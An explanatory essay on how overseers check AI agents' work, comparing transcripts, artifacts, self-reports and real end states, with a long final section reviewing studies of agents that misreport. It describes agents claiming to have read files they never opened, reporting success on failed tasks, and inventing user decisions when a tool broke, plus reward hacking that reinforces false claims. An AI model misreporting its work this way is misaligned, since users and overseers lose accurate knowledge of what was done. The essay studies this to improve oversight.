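# Verifying an AI agent's real-world effects versus inspecting the artifacts it hands over

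## What can be checked when an AI agent finishes a task

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools to change files, records or other parts of the world. Unlike a chatbot that only answers a question, an agent runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, describes the agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person's input. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip reads them, works out what each expense was and files the claims in the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy.

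Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained neural network that decides what to do next. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model runs. The tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense system, and the environment is the place where it runs, including the files and websites it can reach. The model produces only text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests, such as a request to book a certain seat on a certain flight. The harness passes the request to the booking service, the service acts on it, and the model reads the reply before taking its next step. The rest of the model's text is ordinary prose, much of it addressed to the user, and it doesn't have to match the tool calls. A model can write that it has booked a flight without having written the booking request, or it can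 send the request and misread the error that comes back.

Engineers who test agents use separate terms for what an agent says it did and what it actually changed. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end its run with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

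### Five things to look at

Suppose the traveller in this example has a meeting in Lisbon on Tuesday and has also asked the agent for a one-page itinerary. The overseer is the person, program or other model that judges the agent's work. It could check the log of the run (the transcript), the itinerary (the artifact), the closing message (the report), the reservation record (the end state), or whether the traveller gets to the meeting (the downstream effect).

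The **transcript** is the full record of the run: the traveller's request, the agent's searches and the fares that came back, any visible reasoning, the call to the booking tool and the tool's reply. The model writes the messages, the reasoning and the calls, while the booking service writes the replies. A reply from the service is better evidence than the agent's commentary, but it doesn't prove that the reservation still exists, because an airline can accept a request and drop it an hour later when the card payment fails. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made by the agents of Anthropic's customers. Some of the calls ordered financial trades, and Anthropic could not determine whether anyone executed them.

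The transcript grows as the agent works, so an overseer can follow along and interrupt. It is easy to store but takes a lot of work to read. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a study of 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the fuller account of the same study, reports that many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. Newer runs can be far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The run generated about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89 percent of them in work delegated to 79 sub-agents.

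Nobody reads all of the logs, so reviewers sample them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests pulling out successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut. Reviewers can also give the logs to another model, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that its judgments are more text to check and that it can overstate its confidence. Reading logs can show why an agent failed. In the AI Security Institute's study, one agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts, which would have looked like inability from the pass rate alone.

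The **artifact** is what the agent hands over for use or judgment, here the itinerary, elsewhere a piece of code, a design or a research manuscript. The agent writes all of it, and it is ready when the run ends. A program can run a test suite on an artifact in minutes, while an expert may need a day to check it. Their results can also differ for the same artifact. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would decline to merge half of the fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks.

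A finished artifact also doesn't show how it was made. Pilditch and colleagues note that a polished research paper may conceal fabricated data, invented citations or deep conceptual mistakes. In the transcript of the 13-million-token run, they found mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. That would have been hard to see from the manuscript alone. Similarly, the itinerary can give the right airline, flight number and departure time even if nobody has reserved the seat.

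The **report** is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. It is also an artifact, but I treat it separately because it consists entirely of claims about the others. "Your flight has been booked" is a complete report. It comes with the last message and takes a second to read, and a busy user may read nothing else. Its weakness is that the agent is describing its own work. False reports also occur outside laboratory tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which agents often misstated their success.

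The **end state** is the condition of the environment when the agent stops. In the flight example, it is the rows in the reservation database. Anthropic's guide calls this the "outcome", but Kirgis and colleagues use that word for the pass-or-fail result that a benchmark reports. The agent's actions produce the end state, but the booking system records it, so an overseer can check it without relying on anything the agent wrote. The overseer can query the database as soon as the run ends, with almost no effort.

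The expense comes from having a database to query and knowing what it should contain. For training and testing, companies build imitations of real services. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build these environments. They put the cost of a website replica at about $20,000 and that of a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000. Each task, with the check that scores it, usually costs another $200 to $2,000.

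Deciding what the database should contain takes judgment. Anthropic reports that on one simulated flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered a loophole in the airline's policy and found the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure. A test can also pass an agent that made a mistake, because a query covers only what its author thought to check. A query for the Lisbon reservation will pass an agent that booked the seat twice. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and they note that a simple score does not distinguish a coding agent that fails on a syntax error from one that deletes an entire branch of the code.

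An end-state check also happens after the agent has acted. This is tolerable when someone can reverse the action, and most actions seem to be reversible. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, Claude classified only 0.8 percent of them as irreversible. For an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, an end-state check can establish what happened but cannot prevent it.

The **downstream effect** is what later follows from the end state, or from people using the artifact, compared with what would otherwise have happened. For example, the traveller reaches Lisbon on time, or the meeting moves and the fare turns out to be non-refundable. Nobody routinely records these effects, so someone has to collect the evidence and also estimate what would have happened without the agent. If the traveller would have booked the same seat unaided in ten minutes, the agent's effect was to save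 ten minutes, and the trip is not evidence of a larger effect.

Anthropic's guide describes some drawbacks of checking real-world effects. Monitoring live systems shows how agents perform in real use, but the signals are noisy and problems reach users before the developers notice them. User feedback is sparse and comes mainly from people with serious complaints. An A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions of the agent, measures actual user outcomes, but it takes days or weeks and needs a lot of traffic.

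In artifact inspection, overseers examine what the agent hands over, such as the itinerary or the closing message. An effect check observes the end state or the downstream effect without relying on the agent's own account, for instance by querying the airline's database. Reading a transcript falls somewhere between the two. Its tool replies come from outside the agent, but they record what a service returned at one moment in the run, and the world may have changed since.

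### Graders and training

Turning a check into a score requires a grader, which Anthropic defines as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. A grader may be a program, a model or a person. A program that looks for the Lisbon reservation is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may reject a valid result that its author did not expect. A model with a written rubric can judge less clear-cut qualities, such as whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly. It costs more than a program, its verdicts vary from one run to the next, and someone has to calibrate it against human judgment. Human experts are slow and expensive, but their judgment is the standard for the other two. One task can use several graders. In the guide's example of a customer refund, code confirms that the refund was processed and that the agent checked the customer's identity, while a model assesses whether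 the agent showed empathy.

Any of these checks can reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95 percent after these faults were corrected and it was run with a less restrictive harness.

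Developers use graders to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, as Barber and Denain describe it, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some widely used methods compare several attempts at the same task, then make behaviour from the high-scoring attempts more likely and behaviour from the low-scoring ones less likely. With these methods, the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score.

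Suppose the model in the flight example makes 64 attempts. In 20 it makes a real reservation and announces it, in another 20 it sends the same message without making a reservation, and in the other 24 it admits failure. A grader that reads only the closing message gives the first two groups equal scores, so training makes the announcement more likely whether or not a reservation exists. If the grader queries the database instead, the false announcements score no better than the admissions of failure. The model and the task are the same in both cases, so the difference in what training reinforces comes from what the grader checks.

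Most graders measure a stand-in for what people want. In Rogero's examples, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stands in for working code. Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader while violating the purpose of the task. Goodhart's law is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### The same check in three uses

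A developer can use the same database query to train a booking agent, test it before release, and accept or reject its work once customers depend on it. A flaw in the query causes different harm in each case.

Training amplifies the flaw. If the query counts unpaid reservations as bookings, each unpaid reservation that scores well makes the next one more likely, and the finished model continues to make them in settings where nobody runs the query. People who buy and build training tasks told Barber and Denain that they cared most about making the tasks resistant to reward hacking, and that this takes many rounds of revision.

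In testing before release, the flaw misleads anyone who relies on the score. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that whether the model understood it was cheating matters little for measurement. If a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, the test may not be measuring what the evaluator thinks it is. The flaw also distorts comparisons, since a model that follows the intent of the instructions can score lower than one that exploits the loophole. Using the same query for training and testing makes this worse, because a model that has learned to satisfy a faulty query will pass a test built on it.

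Once an agent is in use, a flawed check lets through one bad piece of work at a time, and the harm depends on what that piece was. A good test score gives only limited assurance about a particular task. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so a traveller still needs to know whether their own booking is right. The traveller can see only what the airline chooses to show, whereas a developer can query every table in a simulated airline.

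An overseer has to decide which of the five to trust, and for what. That would be easy if a sufficiently expert reader could predict the real-world effect of the itinerary, code or plan by reading it.

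## Whether an effect can be judged from the artifact alone

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare claimed that a reader can in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text, by deduction alone. If that were true of everything an agent hands over, overseers would only need to become better readers. The main objection has nothing to do with the reader's skill. Much of what determines an artifact's effect lies outside the artifact. As a formula:

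effect = f(artifact, setting)

The setting is everything else that affects what happens, such as the computer that runs a program, the people who read a plan, or the state of an airline's records on a given morning. The function f stands for how the artifact and the setting combine. The argument has three premises.

1. An effect depends on the artifact and on the setting it enters. This is a premise about f: the same artifact can have a different effect in a different setting. An itinerary with a 40-minute connection works if the first flight lands on time and fails if it lands late.
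2. An overseer who inspects an artifact has the artifact itself but only a model of the setting, made up of documents, test data and general knowledge. This is a premise about the setting term. The overseer works out f(artifact, model) and treats the answer as f(artifact, setting).
3. The model omits things that matter. This is a premise about the gap between the model and the setting.

So an overseer can read the artifact correctly, reason without a mistake, and still be wrong about the effect.

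The argument shows that sound inspection can fail, not that it usually does. Every model leaves things out, but the omissions may make no difference for a particular artifact. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise, which has to be settled case by case.

### Correct programs and false alarms

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The cause was the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concluded that a proof that the station's software was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

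Such a proof compares a program, which lists the steps the computer will take, with a specification, which describes the desired behaviour without saying how to achieve it. It shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. But engineers write both in terms of the same model of the world, and the proof doesn't check that model against the world. If the designers at Thule didn't think of the moon, their specification would have omitted it too, and the proof would still have succeeded. Smith thought computer scientists should call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

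He also described a mistake that has little to do with the setting. Suppose a programmer wants to factor numbers and specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program satisfies the specification, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14, which the specification allows. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, but a new version of the program can return −1 and −14. Both proofs are valid, but neither program is useful to someone who wanted 2 and 7.

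Everyday objects are no easier to specify. Smith imagined a contract that specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power use, cost and volume. A supplier could satisfy it with a very cold plastic bag, or with a machine that throws things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator could break the contract if its owner put a running toaster inside.

Both problems fall under the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification, which checks a product against its specification, and validation, which checks it against what people need where they will use it. The factoring program passes verification but fails validation, as would a "proven" warning system whose model left out the moon. As early as 1979, in a *Letter to the Editor* of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, a developer with ten years' experience of statistical software separated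 bugs in programs from errors in specifications, and could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have helped. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert quoted by the blogger egdaylight, later went further and attributed "virtually all" accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to program verification on other grounds. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. In terms of the formula, his point was that the setting includes the computer. Smith describes such a case, in which a faulty chip in another American warning system put random digits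 into the count of incoming missiles and caused another false alert.

The replies to Fetzer's article were angry. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, called the article a gross misunderstanding and denied that verification aims at an absolute guarantee. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each shown how to prove a small program correct in the 1940s, using the method now called inductive assertions. The prover attaches statements to certain points in the program and shows that if one statement holds, the next will hold when the program reaches it.

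Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, argues against the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim as Ladkin states it. But such a specification is useless for predicting what a program will do, and Fetzer's stated conclusion was about a general and completely reliable method. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

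So the disagreement is smaller than the tone of the letters suggests. A proof can establish what a program does, given assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. An overseer who receives code with such a proof still has to find out whether the assumptions hold.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem can look like a stronger reason to distrust inspection. It concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, that is, on which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether that program has it.

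The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to solve a problem that Turing had shown to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program prints "booked" for at least one input. For any program q and input x, we can write a new program that runs q on x, discards the result, and then prints "booked". The new program prints the word if q eventually stops and prints nothing if q runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether q stops on x, which no algorithm can decide for every program and input. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

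The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "booked" will print "booked", and Turing's and von Neumann's proofs remain valid. A checker can also avoid wrong answers if it sometimes returns "don't know". Or the overseer can require the agent to supply a proof with its code, since checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is very hard. According to Smith, verifiers in 1985 could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. AI systems that write long formal proofs have made size less of an obstacle.

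Rice's theorem also concerns only the artifact. Even if a checker could decide every property of every program, it would have approved missile-warning software that met a specification that did not account for the moon.

### A proof, a protein, a patch and a memo

The setting matters to different degrees for different artifacts, and least for a machine-checked proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the overseer wants a true theorem, the proof is all the agent has to deliver, and the theorem's truth doesn't depend on where or when it is used. The overseer still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

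A committee of five outside experts reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were concentrating on whether the submission's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. On November 25, they explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Inspecting the artifact was enough here, but it required experts who knew what the theorem should state.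 They also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work, which a proof checker does not look for.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them checked in Lean. They warn that an AI can misread a conjecture while formalizing it and then produce a flawless proof of a trivial version. They illustrate the problem with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. The formula holds for the shapes Euler had in mind, but the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside it. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they had a definition of "polyhedron" that excluded such cases. The Yang–Mills review supports the warning,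 since the first statement was too weak, but it also shows that a competent group can find and fix the fault.

DeMillo and Lipton also describe errors in the checker itself. AI tools got invalid proofs past Lean, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Nanoda, an independent checker, missed the errors too. In these cases the artifact was checked incorrectly, so the remedy is a better checker, and observing the proof in use would add little.

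De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. On this view, a proof that nobody can read has almost no value, even if it is valid. That seems too strong, because a mathematician can build on a result without understanding its proof. But if an overseer wants mathematicians to learn a new technique, the kernel's acceptance of the proof is no evidence that they have learned it.

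Whether a designed protein works depends on something outside the design. A binder, for example, is a protein meant to stick to a particular target molecule. A designer can examine its predicted shape on a screen, but whether it sticks depends on physics and chemistry that the software only approximates. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed small binders from the targets' three-dimensional structures, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. By the report's count, 35 of the 322 designs that reached the laboratory bound to their targets, or 10.9 percent.

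The other 287 had also passed the screening, so an overseer who took a place on the shortlist as proof of binding would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. Nobody intended the screening as a guarantee, and a success rate of one in nine can be useful when a failure wastes only a laboratory test.

The results were much better when the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. 凤凰网 reports that 128 of 182 redesigned sequences for nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, bound to their targets, as did 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies. This is probably because the designers started from molecules that already worked, so they had less to predict. Binding in a laboratory test is still not the final effect, since the protein may do nothing useful in a patient.

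Developers can run a patch, which is a change to existing software, before they accept it, but the run only shows what the code does in a setting they built. Suppose an agent patches an airline's payment code so that it tries again when a charge fails. In the tests, a stand-in for the bank replies at once, and every test passes. The real bank sometimes takes a charge and replies a minute later, so the patched code assumes the charge failed and takes the money twice. The tests correctly established f(patch, test setting), but the customer was in a different setting. Smith made the same point about simulations, which are built from models and so cannot reveal where those models differ from the world. Tests can also leave out things that maintainers care about, which is one reason maintainers reject patches that pass.

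Developers can narrow the gap by testing with recorded traffic from the real bank. If they release the patch to one percent of customers and watch the accounts, they are checking its effects rather than inspecting the patch.

A policy memo has no effect until someone acts on it. Suppose an agent writes a memo recommending that a company make its staff book flights three weeks ahead. An overseer can check the memo's fares, arithmetic and sources, but the savings depend on whether the finance director adopts the rule and how staff respond. Staff might book early, then change their meetings and pay to rebook. Even if travel costs fall, the overseer has to ask whether they would have fallen anyway.

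Smith thought people could hardly specify human behaviour formally, let alone prove much about it. He noticed that designers often avoid this problem by specifying how the machine responds to its operators. They can then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, but not that it will launch a missile only in a real attack, which is what everyone wants to know. Similarly, an overseer can certify that a memo recommending a rule for staff is accurate and well argued. That is useful, but it doesn't establish what effect the memo will have. An overseer who also decides whether to adopt the rule knows somewhat more, but still not how the staff will respond.

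### When inspection is enough

Inspecting the artifact is enough when its predicted effect in the overseer's model of the setting, f(artifact, model), matches its effect in the actual setting, f(artifact, setting), in the respects the overseer cares about. The overseer must check for the right thing, as the Yang–Mills committee took care to do, and have a reliable way to check it. The setting must also either make no difference, as with the truth of a theorem, or be simple enough for the overseer's model to include what matters.

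Smith borrowed the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas where people have already clearly defined the relevant objects and relationships. His examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes coming into airports. In negotiations and teaching, the objects and relationships are much less clearly defined. An overseer can therefore rely more on reading an agent's stock reconciliation than on reading its plan for a pay negotiation, even if the plan is better written.

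An overseer can't tell from the artifact whether the model of the setting is good enough. The evidence has to come from earlier cases in which someone inspected similar work and then observed what happened. A laboratory that has tested 322 designs knows roughly how well its screening predicts results on similar targets. In Smith's account, people likewise accept programs mostly because the programs have worked in actual use for a substantial time, and a proof is at best added insurance. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, also points to failures so subtle that only experience revealed them. So inspection can suffice for the next artifact because effect checks have already shown that inspection worked on earlier ones. That record is less informative when the setting changes or the agent starts producing a different kind of work.

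How good the track record must be depends on the consequences of an error. A research group can work with binders that fail nine times in ten, but a traveller can't use an agent whose reservations are missing that often, even if its itineraries look plausible.

Some effects are too harmful to wait for and observe. Smith was writing about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed American missile defence known as Star Wars, which experts expected to need at least ten million lines of code. The only full test would have been a nuclear war. AI agents can pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent writes a script that will erase a hospital's patient records, an overseer who waits to check the end state will find the records already erased.

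Inspection is better suited to rejecting such a script than to approving a safe one. An overseer can reject an artifact after finding one realistic setting in which it does serious harm, but approving it requires that it behave acceptably in every setting it is likely to meet, including ones the overseer hasn't thought of. An overseer who finds a command that deletes the records, and knows that the hospital has no backup, can block the script and ask for another without a complete model of the hospital.

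A partial model will miss some harms and can predict others that won't happen. The alarm at Thule was one such false prediction, and acting on it would have been catastrophic. But holding back a script for an hour while someone checks for a backup does little harm, so an overseer can accept many such false alarms to prevent one irreversible loss.

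## Agents that report work they did not do

An agent's report on its own work is the weakest evidence among the artifacts it hands over. An overseer can test an itinerary by looking up the flight number, or a patch by running it, but can only test a claim like "I checked every file" by comparing it with another record. Which faults the overseer finds depends on which record they use.

### Three ways a report can be wrong

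A report is a "false success" if it claims completion but the end state contradicts the claim. It is an "overclaim" if it describes work that the transcript shows the agent did not do. An "unsupported claim" is one that the records neither establish nor contradict.

Each fault can occur alone. Suppose the airline's system returns a confirmation number, then drops the reservation while the agent is still writing the itinerary. If the agent reports that it booked the flight, that is a false success, even though the transcript supports the report. A second agent books the seat correctly but says it compared fares on twelve airlines when it searched three. That is an overclaim, although the reservation is valid. A third agent tells the traveller that the hotel will hold the room until midnight. Many hotels do, so the claim may well be true, but the hotel's reply didn't mention it.

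An overseer therefore has to check the database to find the missing reservation and the transcript to find the missing fare searches. Neither is enough to confirm the hotel room, so someone has to ask the hotel.

### Reviews that skipped files

Overclaiming is the easiest of these faults to measure, because a transcript records which files an agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five review jobs, which make up a test called OverclaimBench. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), examine the configuration of a company's servers (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 files). The tools worked, and each collection was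 small enough for the proprietary models to take in at once. In the prompts, the researchers also asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review. Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, the researchers first identified every line that appears in only one of a job's files. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent in the result of a tool call. This could happen when the agent opened, searched or printed the file, but not when it only saw the file's name. Reading by sub-agents counted too. A program worked all this out from the transcript. If any files were untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of those files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or claimed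 to have read files it never touched. When the researchers repeated these judgments eight times per run, all eight agreed for 91 percent of the runs.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of the runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning that it had skipped files. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. In one of the proof reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one file out of 240 and told the user it had read all 240 in full.

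A true statement could also mislead by leaving something out. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it didn't say that it had not looked inside 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. Disclosing such a gap is easy, as Claude Opus 5 showed in another run when it reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

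The researchers had also planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a disabled fraud alarm. The table compares how often the agents missed them.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
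| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8 percent of the others, so the misses came mainly from incomplete reading rather than from the false claim itself. A user who learns that 113 proofs are unread can send someone to read them, but a false claim removes that warning.

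These coverage figures overstate how much the agents read. One run of GPT-5.6-sol counted as complete because it read at least part of all 240 proofs, but it read only 57 percent of the lines. Coverage also doesn't measure whether an agent took in what it read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the bad step in its correct textbook form, certified the proof, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. The transcripts of those runs show that the model received the whole file.

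In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the use of sub-agents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, but the number of misleading reports still fell from about 276 to 183. Delegation therefore helped users by getting more of the work done, but it did not make the reports on unfinished work more honest.

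The rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalizing from five scenarios.

### Reports from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines work that was not set up as a test. It uses *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report's claims with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it plainly went beyond them, but not merely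 because a test was absent. Their category therefore covers both overclaims and unsupported claims.

Of the reports examined, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The percentage describes only the sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. Some claims could not be settled from the records and were counted as faithful, which would lower the percentage.

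In one session, a developer asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged. The routine split the setup instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. The agent had changed the code, but its claim about the effect was false. The developer's restart, a small effect check, exposed the false claim.

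This combination of real work and a false conclusion is typical. Yang and colleagues separately sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3 percent of them overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check had examined an older version. Anyone who saw the passing tests or the health check would have had good reason to believe the report. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a claim.

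The researchers also built a detector, FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra their list of typical faults and having it check a report claim by claim against the records. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the claims that the annotators had marked unfaithful, while the baseline caught 60 percent. 91 percent of FaithDetector's flags were correct, compared with 79 percent of the baseline's. Its macro-F1, a score that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06 percent, compared with 80.42 percent for the baseline. The test measures agreement with annotators who read the same records, and neither they nor the detector can catch a false claim that leaves no trace in those records.

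*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe overselling of success in about 2 percent of sessions, a figure that looks much more reassuring. The study, from the research organization Transluce, examined about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

The figures are compatible because the 2 percent covers only the worst cases. To count as severe, a misleading report had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or consequential, such as one that hid an irreversible deletion. Honest mistakes did not qualify. Transluce found overselling of any severity in 34.7 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, close to the 37 percent that Yang and colleagues found. The similarity is partly coincidental, since Transluce had a model judge whole sessions while Yang's team annotated single reports.

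In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each question and wrote the choices into a file that other agents would treat as settled. When it presented the user with a summary of "Decisions Captured", the user asked where the answers had come from.

The rate of severe overselling was 1.8 percent in SWE-chat but 0.1 percent in Transluce's own sessions, and only 5.7 percent of Transluce's sessions contained overselling of any kind. The users, models and tasks all differed between the two datasets, so the study can't isolate the cause of the gap. The gap does suggest that no single rate of false reporting applies to coding agents in general.

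Developers also can't rely on noticing the bad cases themselves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure in delegated work, including agents that misrepresent their actions. Users thought the kinds they rated as more severe were also harder to notice.

### Claims checked against the end state

To count false successes, researchers need tasks with a known correct end state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a workshop paper, used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, tau2-bench. In each, an agent built on one of eight model families tries to help a simulated customer, and a program then compares the system's final state with the state the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by whether the closing message contained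 phrases like "has been processed" or phrases like "I cannot", then checked 200 of the labels by hand and found that 91.5 percent matched.

Agents claimed success in 45 percent of the failed airline runs and 47 percent of the failed retail runs. A little over a fifth of the runs in each domain failed, so about one conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success. The phrase search is imprecise and may count an agent that made the promised refund but got another part of the task wrong.

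In telecom the figure was 3 percent of failures. Only the agent can change the records in the airline and retail tasks, but the telecom customer can also see and change the state of things, so a customer who is told that the phone works again can check it. This may explain the low figure, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and telecom differs from the other domains in other ways too. The phrase search probably isn't responsible. If it had missed many telecom claims, more of the closing messages should have been unclassifiable, but the share was 18 percent, against 17 percent for airlines.

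Advani then asked five models to read transcripts and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification. Advani attributes this to the judges giving credit for confident closing language. Three of them rated conversations with phrases like "successfully processed" as much more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, although the agent had failed in both.

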